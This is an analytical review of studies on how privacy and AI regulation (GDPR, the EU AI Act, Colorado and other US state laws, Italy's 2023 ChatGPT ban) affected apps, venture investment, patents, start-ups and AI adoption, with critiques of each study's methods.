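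The study had no comparison group, because app makers worldwide have European users. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law's effects spread far beyond Europe, but the rates would also be similar if something other than the law was removing the apps.

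Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google itself caused the loss of apps from its store. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones, its first such purge in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied. So many developers probably did not give up independently on the same day. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse.

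Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, were nearly twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. But Google had also threatened to remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The missing apps had also received fewer updates, which could mean that their developers didn't want to pay for compliance, or that they were the outdated apps Google was looking to remove. It is therefore unknown how many apps left because of the law. Users lost little, since the apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage.

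The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because the number in Apple's store also fell by about half. The fall lasted until at least 2020, when AppBrain, which tracks Google's store, counted about 60,000 new apps a quarter, compared with about 200,000 before the law. However, the decline began in 2017. Developers may have been anticipating the GDPR, or the market may have become so crowded that fewer of them saw an opening. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the two explanations.

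Many of the apps that never appeared would probably have been useful. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would have deterred only the ones that hardly anyone wanted. Newly launched apps' share of total usage fell by 45.3%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. That estimate assumes the GDPR caused the entire fall in new apps, so it is probably too high.

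Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. Because of the new requirements and costs, one in seven had removed an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that they had already developed. The survey couldn't reach developers who had quit, or count apps that nobody started, so it can't confirm the 47% figure.

Alongside these losses, new apps became a little less intrusive. The share asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards, though part of that decline continued an earlier trend.

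### American investors in Europe

European start-ups depend heavily on American venture capital. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, using American start-ups as the comparison group. After May 2018, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group, and the amount invested fell by 13.2%. Deals led by European investors fell less, and the evidence for that decline was weaker. They estimated the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year.

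This comparison can exaggerate the loss. If an American investor chooses a start-up in Boston over one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and the comparison group gains one, so the measured gap grows by two. American investors may have made this kind of switch. A graph in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows their monthly deals at home rising from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR, while their European deals fell from around 80 to 50. The comparison also attributes to the GDPR the effects of anything else that made the United States more attractive in 2018, such as that year's corporate tax cut.

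The current version of the same paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), deals with much of this by testing whether the gap between data-heavy industries and others widened more in Europe than in the United States. A tax cut that helped all American start-ups equally would not affect the result. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the change expected from the other groups. This is good evidence that the privacy law itself put investors off. But if some of them moved their money from European advertising software to European biotechnology, Europe as a whole lost less than 19.2%.

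The effect seems to have weakened but not disappeared. In the earlier version, the drop in deals involving American investors reached 26% during the first ten months and had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019, when the data end. Some American investors adapted by joining rounds led by Europeans, who could presumably judge local compliance more easily.

New companies suffered most. Deals led by American investors fell by about 23% for start-ups that had never raised money, and by about 16% where the investor had already led an earlier round in the same company. Nobody knows how many of the unfunded start-ups would have succeeded, but if their success is as hard to predict as that of apps, investors probably passed over some good ones.

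Some of the money moved to firms that could help with compliance. An earlier study by several of the same economists found that investment in European start-ups fell by 36%, according to *Academic report*, a notice by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Investment in start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50%. As with green patents, counting only the new activity would have made the law look good for innovation.

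### Less data, at a small cost to most firms

Demirer and colleagues had a better comparison group than the app researchers. Using records from a global cloud-computing provider from 2015 to 2021, they compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States, most of which the GDPR wouldn't cover. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing. A graph in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows the gap still widening after seven quarters, so this effect didn't fade as the investors' reaction did.

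The researchers then estimated that the cost of data would have to rise by 22.4% on average, and by 28.1% for software firms, to make firms cut back this far. The increases were larger for smaller firms. But data accounts for less than a quarter of what firms spend on data and computing together, and most firms spend far more on other things. Total production costs therefore rose by only 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all the industries studied, that still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

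Much of the data firms lost was probably of marginal value to them, because losing a quarter of their data should otherwise have cost them more than this. One of the law's aims was to persuade firms not to hoard personal data. However, the estimate covers only costs that vary with production, so it leaves out fixed spending on compliance and any loss of innovation. Surveys put the average cost of compliance at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones.

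A small rise in costs can also cut profits sharply. Suppose a software firm has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million. If its costs rise by 0.62%, or about $560,000, its $10 million profit falls by 5.6%. This helps explain why, in a study of 61 countries cited by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, profits fell by 8% on average, and sales by only 2%, at firms that depended heavily on EU markets. Small technology firms lost more than average, while big IT service providers had no significant decline.

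### The AI patent study

Campaigners like to quote one GDPR study, *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025), because it deals with AI directly. It covers 559,962 AI patents that inventors from 48 countries filed in the United States between 2000 and 2019. It found that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer of these patents than if they had kept pace with countries that had weaker privacy laws.

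Peter Leroe-Munoz of the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, presents this as the result of seven years under the GDPR. In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, he says it "should be a warning to policymakers around the globe". But the study's "after" period begins in 2011, when an EU data protection body called for reform of the old privacy rules. Seven of its nine "after" years came before the GDPR began to apply, and the data end 19 months after that date.

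Yoon and colleagues defend the early date by arguing that inventors respond when a policy is announced. It is hard to believe that many inventors abandoned AI research in 2011 because of a law the EU passed five years later. The same period included Europe's debt crisis and the rise of deep learning, in which American and Chinese companies invested heavily. Yoon and colleagues check that the two groups of countries followed similar trends before 2011, and they control for research spending and economic growth. Neither step rules out a later AI boom that was stronger outside Europe.

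The researchers report that the effect remains if they use 2016 or 2018 as the starting year, or leave out the countries with the most patents. Those checks make the result more credible, but a 2018 start leaves very little time for a law to affect patents. The estimate varies greatly with national culture. In EU countries that score high on "indulgence", a measure of how freely people pursue enjoyment, AI patenting rose relative to the comparison group. If paperwork were the main cause of the decline, it should have held back inventors in those countries too. Since the study counts patents without measuring their quality, it can't show whether Europe lost important inventions or trivial ones.

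*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) compared patent applicants that relied more on EU markets with those that relied less, from 2010 to 2021. The more exposed applicants filed more patents for AI methods that need little data and fewer for methods that need a lot. Total AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen, and established companies strengthened their position. The shift towards methods that need little data is the more convincing result, because a law that makes data expensive should produce it, while a general European slump would have reduced both kinds of patent.

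*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant effect. But Yoon and colleagues excluded Israel from their comparison group because its privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR, so the thesis might have missed a real effect. The GDPR may have slightly reduced AI patenting in Europe, but 10.8% is not a reliable estimate of the reduction.

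### How far the GDPR resembles AI safety laws

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn against generalising from the GDPR to all technology regulation. AI laws differ so much that the GDPR is a good comparison for only some of them.

| | GDPR | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to comply** | Almost any firm that handles personal data | Firms with AI in hiring, education, policing and similar fields | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
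| **Main burden** | Limits on using data, plus records and assessments | Risk management and documentation | Published risk documents and incident reports |
| **What is left unclear** | Which security measures are "appropriate" | Technical standards that were late | How thorough a risk document has to be |

All these laws create fixed costs and leave firms unsure how much compliance is enough. American investors withdrew most sharply from Europe in the GDPR's first ten months, when its terms were least settled. A vague AI law could cause a similar early dip in investment.

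A law aimed at large firms may also affect small ones. Jia and colleagues describe how start-ups relied on the big platforms for guidance on complying with the GDPR, although many platforms announced their plans only around the day it took effect. Google left website publishers responsible for obtaining consent. Many businesses now build products on models from a few AI developers. A law that covered only frontier developers could still hurt these businesses if a developer passed its legal duties on to them or withdrew a model.

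The largest losses in the GDPR studies, however, depend on how many firms the law reached. Apps were cheap to make, many people made them, and nobody knew which would succeed, so deterring ordinary developers also prevented some hits. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the 47% fall in new apps provides almost no evidence about the effects of the California and New York laws.

The GDPR also reduced some app developers' income. Advertising brought in more than two-thirds of app revenue, and 38% of the German developers who relied on it reported earning less under the new rules. The frontier laws mainly require disclosure and don't restrict the data a model can learn from. Their fines are also much smaller. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $400 million under the GDPR, compared with $1 million per violation under California's frontier law.

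The AI Act's high-risk rules are much more like the GDPR. A start-up that sells hiring software will have to document its product before it knows whether anyone will buy it. The finding that new and small firms lose most should apply here, and some useful products will probably never reach the market. Any of these laws could also shift research, as the GDPR did by encouraging privacy start-ups and AI methods that need less data.

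The percentages from the GDPR studies can't be applied to AI regulation. The 0.08% to 0.62% rise in production costs doesn't show that it would be cheap, because data and computing make up a small part of most firms' costs but a large part of an AI developer's. The GDPR studies also don't help much in judging licensing or a 90-day review before release, because the GDPR generally lets firms launch products without official approval; the medical device evidence is more useful for that.

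## What AI laws have done to start-ups, patents and investment

The first large studies of the EU's AI Act conflict. European AI patents grew faster than American ones around the time the Commission proposed the Act, but Europe fell behind the United States in founding AI companies. Neither result isolates the effect of the law. There is even less evidence on American state laws. Business groups have published projections of lost jobs, but no study has isolated the laws' effect on innovation.

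### Firms were reacting to a law that did not yet apply

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) sets out the Act's original timetable, from a proposal in April 2021 to full enforcement in August 2027. The EU has since postponed full enforcement. The first bans took effect in February 2025, but the main comparison of AI patents ends in 2021 and the start-up data end in 2023. Both studies therefore capture the effects of anticipating the Act and provide almost no evidence on the cost of complying with it.

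A founder who expects the law to require a risk-management system in a few years may decide not to sell hiring software, while another may hurry to launch before the duties begin. In 2021 founders had to guess what those duties would be, because legislators spent three more years changing the text.

The starting date is also uncertain. The Commission published an AI strategy in 2018 and a white paper on regulating AI in 2020, so some firms may have reacted before the proposal. If so, the years that researchers treat as unregulated already include part of the effect.

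### European AI patents kept growing

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, is the most ambitious defence of European rules. It uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the technologies closest to three EU policies. For the GDPR, these were about 120,000 patents in computer security and cryptography, for the European Green Deal 938,000 in climate technology, and for the AI Act 102,000 in core AI methods such as neural networks.

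They then compared growth in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world. Since many patents are trivial or defensive, they repeated the comparison using only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

| Policy and technology | EU | US | Rest of world | EU, filtered | US, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: security and cryptography | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
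| Green Deal: climate technology | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% | +20.5% | +8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

European patenting didn't fall in any of the three fields, and in AI it grew 19 percentage points more than American patenting. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the evidence contradicts the popular belief that EU regulation stifles innovation. It does contradict the simplest version of that belief, that regulation makes European inventors give up. But AI patents were rising fast almost everywhere, so European ones could have kept rising even if the law did harm. They also grew slightly less than AI patents in the rest of the world.

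The AI comparison has a more serious problem. It compares 2021 alone with the average for 2016 to 2020, and a patent application from 2021 often describes work that began before the April proposal. The method also shows a larger increase for whichever region's AI patents were already growing faster. If European AI patents had grown by a steady 28% a year from 2016 through 2021, and American ones by a steady 23%, it would show increases of 97% for Europe and 78% for the United States, almost exactly what the paper reports.

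The paper's own checks support the same conclusion. When the researchers treated the Act as if it had arrived three years earlier, they still found signs of an effect. They attribute this to firms anticipating the law, but it is at least as likely that European AI patenting was already growing quickly for other reasons.

The quality filter is meant to identify patents that an inventor thought worth filing in several major markets, but it is based on where the applicants and inventors live. A joint application from a German firm and a French one would apparently pass, while an equally important invention by two companies in California would not. The filter may therefore partly measure cooperation between European countries, which EU research programmes fund.

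The filter matters most for the GDPR, where it turns a European deficit of 25 points into a lead of 27. Even without the filter, security and cryptography would be poor places to look for damage from a privacy law, because the law gives firms a reason to buy those technologies. The firms most likely to suffer were those that used personal data.

### The synthetic EU

Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic EU for each policy by weighting other countries to match the EU's earlier record. For the AI Act, the United States made up half of the mix, and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland made up the rest. After the Act was proposed, the real EU's AI share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic EU's.

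To judge whether 3.8 points is unusual, the researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis for each of the 11 comparison countries, none of which had adopted the Act. They then ranked the results. The EU came seventh out of 12 (p = 7/12, or 0.583), which suggests that gaps like Europe's are common in countries with no such law.

With only 12 places in the ranking, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, so even a very large effect would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The synthetic control for the GDPR showed a loss of 4.6 points with a p-value of 0.25, which is also weak evidence but points towards harm. For the Green Deal, no mix of countries resembled Europe closely enough to be useful. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and say they don't rely on the method alone.

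They also tested whether patents followed the law itself or the gradual build-up of EU policy. They counted named EU policy documents on AI and found that the running total predicted patenting better than the Act did. But a running total can only rise, and AI patents were rising too, so many other things that grew over those years would probably have predicted patents nearly as well, even after allowing for a steady trend.

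They also dispute the idea that Europe's AI talent is moving to America. From 2018 to 2022, European applicants filed between 22 and 47 more AI patents a year with American inventors than American applicants filed with European inventors. But the data classify inventors by where they live when they apply, so a researcher who moved from Munich to San Francisco counts as American. The figures therefore can't show how many people left.

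### Does regulation explain only 2% of the gap?

The paper's most quotable number is that regulation accounts for about 2% of the difference between the EU and the United States in research intensity, which is spending on research and development as a share of GDP. The estimate uses 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, or 627 yearly observations. Tomić and Dragičević estimated how research intensity varied with six characteristics of a country, then worked out how much of the transatlantic gap each could explain:

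| Characteristic | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Mix of industries | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to about 155% because the characteristics overlap, so the last row can't be read as a portion of a total. Its confidence interval runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so the data are compatible with regulation explaining anything from nothing to nearly a tenth, but not with it being the main cause.

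Regulation here means the OECD's index of product market regulation, which scores how far a country's rules restrict competition, for instance through barriers to entry. The index doesn't measure the AI Act or the GDPR. Most of the period came before the GDPR applied, and all of it came before the AI Act entered into force. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of either law's effect.

It may also understate the role of regulation in general. If rules discourage technology companies from growing, a country will have fewer high-technology industries, and the calculation will attribute the loss to the country's mix of industries. Capital markets are fragmented partly because each member state has its own bankruptcy and securities law. Counting those laws as regulation would give a much larger figure, which would still be compatible with Bradford's view that Europe's digital rules are a minor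 part of the problem.

Research spending gives the paper's argument mixed support. Around the time the AI Act was proposed, it rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the United States. The EU's share grew, but it fell further behind the United States, as it had been doing since at least 2005.

### Fewer new AI firms

The main evidence on the other side is a student thesis completed in Milan in December 2025. It uses records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups, covering 2005 to 2023, from Crunchbase, a commercial database of young companies. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, it finds a significant decline in EU AI start-ups, relative to American ones, after April 2021. The result held in several checks, including some that took the rest of the world and the GDPR into account.

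The thesis attributes the decline to uncertainty and to the compliance costs that founders expected, and treats it as possibly temporary. This explanation is plausible because new firms have no compliance staff and few reserves, and they lost the most investment after the GDPR. Any deterrent effect of the Act in 2021 was therefore probably on founders.

Yet the thesis found that the GDPR had only a mild and short-lived effect on the founding of AI firms. It would be strange if such a broad law barely discouraged founders when it took effect, while a proposal that required nothing of them for years did serious damage, so something else may have widened the gap after 2021.

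Generative AI is the obvious candidate. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the last year of the data, 2023, falls in the boom that followed. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that once the technology spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. A growing share of the new firms sold AI products.

If the boom was stronger in the United States, which had the leading developers and most of the investors, the comparison would blame the law for the difference. Suppose the EU and the United States each produced 1,000 AI start-ups a year before 2021. Suppose too that the Act had no effect, while the boom raised the European number by 20% and the American number by 40%:

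(1,200 − 1,000) − (1,400 − 1,000) = −200

The method would show a loss of 200 European start-ups that the Act had not caused. Checking that the two regions followed similar trends before 2021 wouldn't help, because the boom came later. Crunchbase may add to the problem if it is slower to list new European firms than new American ones.

### How both results can hold

Patents and new firms come from largely different groups. Large companies and research institutes file many of the patents, while a small start-up may never file one. Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most, so a rule could reduce the number of start-ups but barely affect patenting.

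The two studies also cover different years. The patent comparison ends before ChatGPT's release, and the start-up data run until a year after it. Strong European AI patenting in 2021 would not contradict weak European company formation in 2023.

Subsidies are another reason. The EU paired the AI Act with the €43 billion Chips Act and about €15.3 billion for digital and industrial research. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate this support from the rules, but the two were so closely correlated (above 0.95) that their estimates became unstable. They concluded that the AI result reflects regulation and industrial policy together. Subsidies probably help laboratories that file patents more than they help people deciding whether to start a company, so they might have increased patents despite the rules.

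I would not be surprised if the Act deterred some founders, but the thesis doesn't show how many. A better test would use the Act's categories. Its high-risk duties apply to hiring and education software but not to most games or marketing tools. If expected compliance costs kept founders away, Europe should have lost more start-ups in the first group than in the second, compared with the same two groups in America. A boom that lifted all American AI firms equally would not affect this comparison. The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties allows a second test. If those duties had kept founders away, some should have come back after the postponement.

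### What investors and device makers did

Share prices react within days, so they can help separate the effect of regulation from that of the American boom. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines stock returns around the April 2021 proposal. Firms that had a deeper presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it.

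Investors apparently thought that knowing how to deal with European regulators had become more valuable. That fits the fixed-cost argument, and would also fit established firms continuing to patent while newcomers stayed away. But the study compares listed companies with each other, so it doesn't show whether the proposal raised or lowered the value of the whole industry, and it has no data on firms that were never founded.

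Healthcare is a useful case because the Act treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) looked at device approvals, patent filings and venture funding over six years, before and after the Act was announced. They found no lasting, statistically significant change in any of their sources except the OECD's data, where EU and non-EU averages differed.

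Their article appeared in a journal, *AI & Society*, so it has been through more review than the thesis and the discussion papers. Its design is simpler, though. Medical devices take years to develop, so many of the products approved soon after April 2021 must have been well under way by then. Device makers were also used to strict approval rules, so another set of duties may have worried them less than it would worry a software start-up. The article is decent evidence against an immediate collapse in one industry.

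### What small firms told surveyors

When surveys ask firms about regulation, the answers depend on what the firms have in mind. In an October article for Semafor, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, Jones (2025) reported that nearly 60% of small European technology companies had suffered product delays because of regulation, compared with 44% of American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features.

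The App Association, a trade group that campaigns against rules of this kind, hired a polling firm to question 557 owners and senior managers through an online panel. Of the developers among them, 14% reported significant delays and 45% reported milder ones (*EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings*, 2025).

The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so they can't be the main cause of these delays. The survey asked about regulation in general, and 123 of the firms were in the United Kingdom, where the Act is not domestic law. Developers most often blamed compliance and approval processes, followed by data privacy and security rules. American developers reported delays three-quarters as often as European ones, even though the United States had no comparable federal law. This suggests that much of the complaint is about regulation of all kinds.

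Of the same firms, 61% expected regulation to speed up the adoption of AI by creating clarity and trust. Additional rules would strengthen innovation according to 59%, while only 15% thought they would weaken it. Semafor's article mentions neither result. The largest group, 43%, expected compliance to cost between $5,000 and $25,000 a year, which is about 0.2% to 1.2% of the survey's median revenue of $2.15 million.

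The App Association also claims that delays cost the average European or British firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. No firm reported such a loss. The association calculated most of it by multiplying a typical firm's operating expenses, $1.75 million, by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, and two assumptions about how much the delays matter. For a year's delay, this gives $313,000 in lost savings.

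The formula leaves out how much money AI saves. Firms in the survey that reported savings had cut their costs by a median of 8.9%, and multiplying by that figure reduces the loss from $313,000 to about $28,000. The same correction lowers the association's total to between about $38,000 and $90,000. That range still depends on the association's other assumptions.

Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered 113 AI start-ups in the EU, as well as venture capital firms, while the Act was still a draft. According to KI Bundesverband, a German AI industry association, 73% of the investors expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. Between 33% and 50% of the start-ups' systems looked likely to count as high-risk, far more than the Commission had assumed. Industry groups ran the survey, and start-ups had a reason to sound alarmed while legislators were still negotiating,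 but the results at least show that fear of the Act existed, which the explanation in the Milan thesis requires.

### Venture capital through 2026

AI received about ten times as much venture capital in the United States as in Europe between 2020 and 2025, mainly because the American venture capital market is much larger. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), 34% of the €1.33 trillion in American venture capital went to AI, or about €452 billion. In Europe, 18% of €252 billion went to AI, or about €45 billion.

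If Europe had devoted the same share of its venture capital to AI as the United States did, its AI firms would have received about €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. A law that frightened investors away from AI specifically would mainly reduce that share. Even if the Act caused the whole difference in shares, which is very unlikely, it would not account for most of the gap in AI funding. AI's share of European venture capital has also been growing, and had reached 27% by 2025, after the Act entered into force.

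The shortage is worst for larger companies. EU investors provide most of the money in AI funding rounds below €10 million but only 26% in those above €25 million, where American and British investors dominate. This supports Bradford's point about shallow capital markets. The Commission proposed the Act, so it has an interest in finding causes other than the Act, but its figures on who invests are hard to interpret differently.

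The most recent totals are even less useful for judging a law. HumanX AI (2026), a conference organiser citing Crunchbase, reports that investors put $189 billion into start-ups worldwide in February 2026, with 83% going to OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo. OpenAI alone raised $110 billion, nearly twice what all European start-ups raised in 2025. A comparison of American and European investment that includes that month would mostly measure OpenAI's fundraising.

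European data have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows that IT infrastructure appeared to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, mostly because of a single data entry. Among EU member states alone, the share was 28%, and there was no recovery above the 2021 level. Counting deals instead of money would reduce this problem, as it did in the GDPR studies, but no study has yet used deal counts to isolate the AI Act's effect on investment.

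### Colorado and the other American states

The most alarming American figures are about Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which never took effect. Legislators delayed it twice, according to The Colorado Sun, and then replaced it in May 2026. Any harm it did must have come from people expecting it to take effect.

The numbers come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, which put several assumptions into a model of the state's economy:

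| Assumption | Jobs missing in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital grows 17% less | 328 |
| Venture capital grows 39.6% less | 764 |
| The technology sector adds 40% less to growth | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

The first two percentages come from an early study of the GDPR. The third row applies roughly the same 40% fall, which was in the money raised in an average European venture deal, to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth. This multiplies the loss by 40, and the institute gives no evidence that venture deals and the sector's output would fall by the same proportion.

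The 1% rise in costs is also an assumption, which the institute chose to illustrate a small burden. It is larger than the 0.62% that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software firms under the GDPR, a much broader law. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, then treated an illustrative assumption as a forecast. Crenshaw said the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity, and scaled that up to as many as 713,000 lost jobs nationwide.

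Companies have left Colorado, but the reports cited here don't separate the effect of the state's AI law from that of taxes, housing costs or anything else that affects where a company settles. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) describes a business group's count of at least 98 companies that have moved away, cut back or chosen another state since 2019. The count begins five years before the AI law. In a survey of employers reported by Rocky Mountain Voice, 41% named labour rules as their main concern and 32% named environmental ones. Governor Jared Polis told the *Wall Street Journal* that far more companies were arriving than leaving, as PYMNTS reports.

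The wider complaint is that start-ups can't afford to follow a different law in every state. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, cites a calculation by Harvard researchers in which a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. If nothing else changes, a 20-point drop means the firm was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. Some firms may spend that much, but the example doesn't show how many do.

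Researchers could learn more from the differences between states. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) studies AI content in elections by comparing candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and by comparing them with candidates elsewhere in the same year. A similar design could work for start-ups that sell regulated products, but it would work less well for California's frontier law, which is new and covers a few companies that sell everywhere.

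Choosing the comparison states would take care. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* describes early results suggesting that states are influenced by what their neighbours enact, so a neighbour without a law may soon have one, and its firms may already be preparing. Many state AI laws also provide funding or promote economic development, so simply counting laws would treat subsidies and restrictions as the same thing. Connecticut may offer a cleaner case, since its legislature passed a broad AI and online safety bill in the same month that Colorado retreated, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 05/15/26* (2026).

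## Whether AI rules slow adoption and productivity

Start-ups and patents raise productivity only once people use the new products. A country with few AI start-ups can still raise its output per hour by using AI from elsewhere, but it loses that gain if its rules keep the products out or discourage firms from using them.

AI rules could slow productivity in three steps. A developer responds to a rule by delaying a product, removing features or staying out of the market. Some firms then adopt AI later than they would have, or never. Finally, their staff spend longer on work that AI would have sped up. But one step doesn't always lead to the next. A delayed launch has little effect on adoption if a rival product does the same job, and a firm that would have used AI badly loses nothing by waiting. A rule can also increase adoption if buyers trust a product more because someone has checked it.

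### Products that reached Europe late

Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had told it too little about privacy. Meta released its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but in the EU only in March 2025, having paused the launch there when the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

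None of these delays came from the AI Act. The first two arose from privacy law, and Apple blamed the third on a competition law it was fighting. Three well-known cases are also weak evidence about the average product, since launches that go to plan rarely make the news. The delays probably reduced Europe's output very little, because people who couldn't get Bard in the spring of 2023 could use ChatGPT, except in Italy, where it was officially unavailable for four weeks.

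### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off Italian users and restored access on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns. Everyone in the country lost the tool at once, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

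Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured output as the chance that a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, or 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4% a day, and then recovered. The fall occurred only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

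Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time setting up these tools.

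A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days of the ban. The earlier 50% figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of the ban's effect. Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects, but less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and other programmers accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them faulty code that took time to fix.

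*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal throughout the ban and for weeks before and after it. Italian output fell by 6.4%, or about 0.4 fewer contributions a week for the average programmer. Beginners lost the most, which contradicts the four-day study. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show the effect because software takes weeks to plan, write and test. That is a good reason to prefer their estimate, although both studies count contributions to public projects, which doesn't show how valuable the code was.

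The ban also affected finance. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than less exposed ones during the ban. If that figure refers to share prices, lost work can't explain it, because a company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules.

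Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT is a poor guide to the effects of a safety law. Italians had no time to prepare, whereas the AI Act gives firms years of notice and leaves most products on sale, so the ban should have been more disruptive than a planned rule. But programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and anyone with a VPN could reach ChatGPT, so studies of the ban understate the harm of losing AI altogether. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and firms rely on AI more now, so the same ban would probably do more harm today. The ban is much more like the American export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take down two models, than like a law that makes developers publish risk documents.

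### How many firms use AI

*Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption*, which uses data from the EU's statistics agency, reports that 20% of EU firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. Germany's figure was 26%, the eighth highest in the EU. There, 23% of firms with 10 to 49 workers used AI, compared with 57% of firms with 250 or more.

Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated AI adoption in Britain at 15% in September 2024, up five percentage points from a year earlier. The British and EU figures come from different years and questionnaires, so they don't show that Britain is behind.

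The AI Act applies throughout the EU, so it can't easily explain why Germany is six points above the average. Fixed compliance costs could produce a gap between small and large firms, but so could small firms' lack of specialists. The Act's high-risk duties also don't apply yet. In the British survey, the main barriers were difficulty finding a use for AI, lack of expertise, and cost, each named by only 6% of firms.

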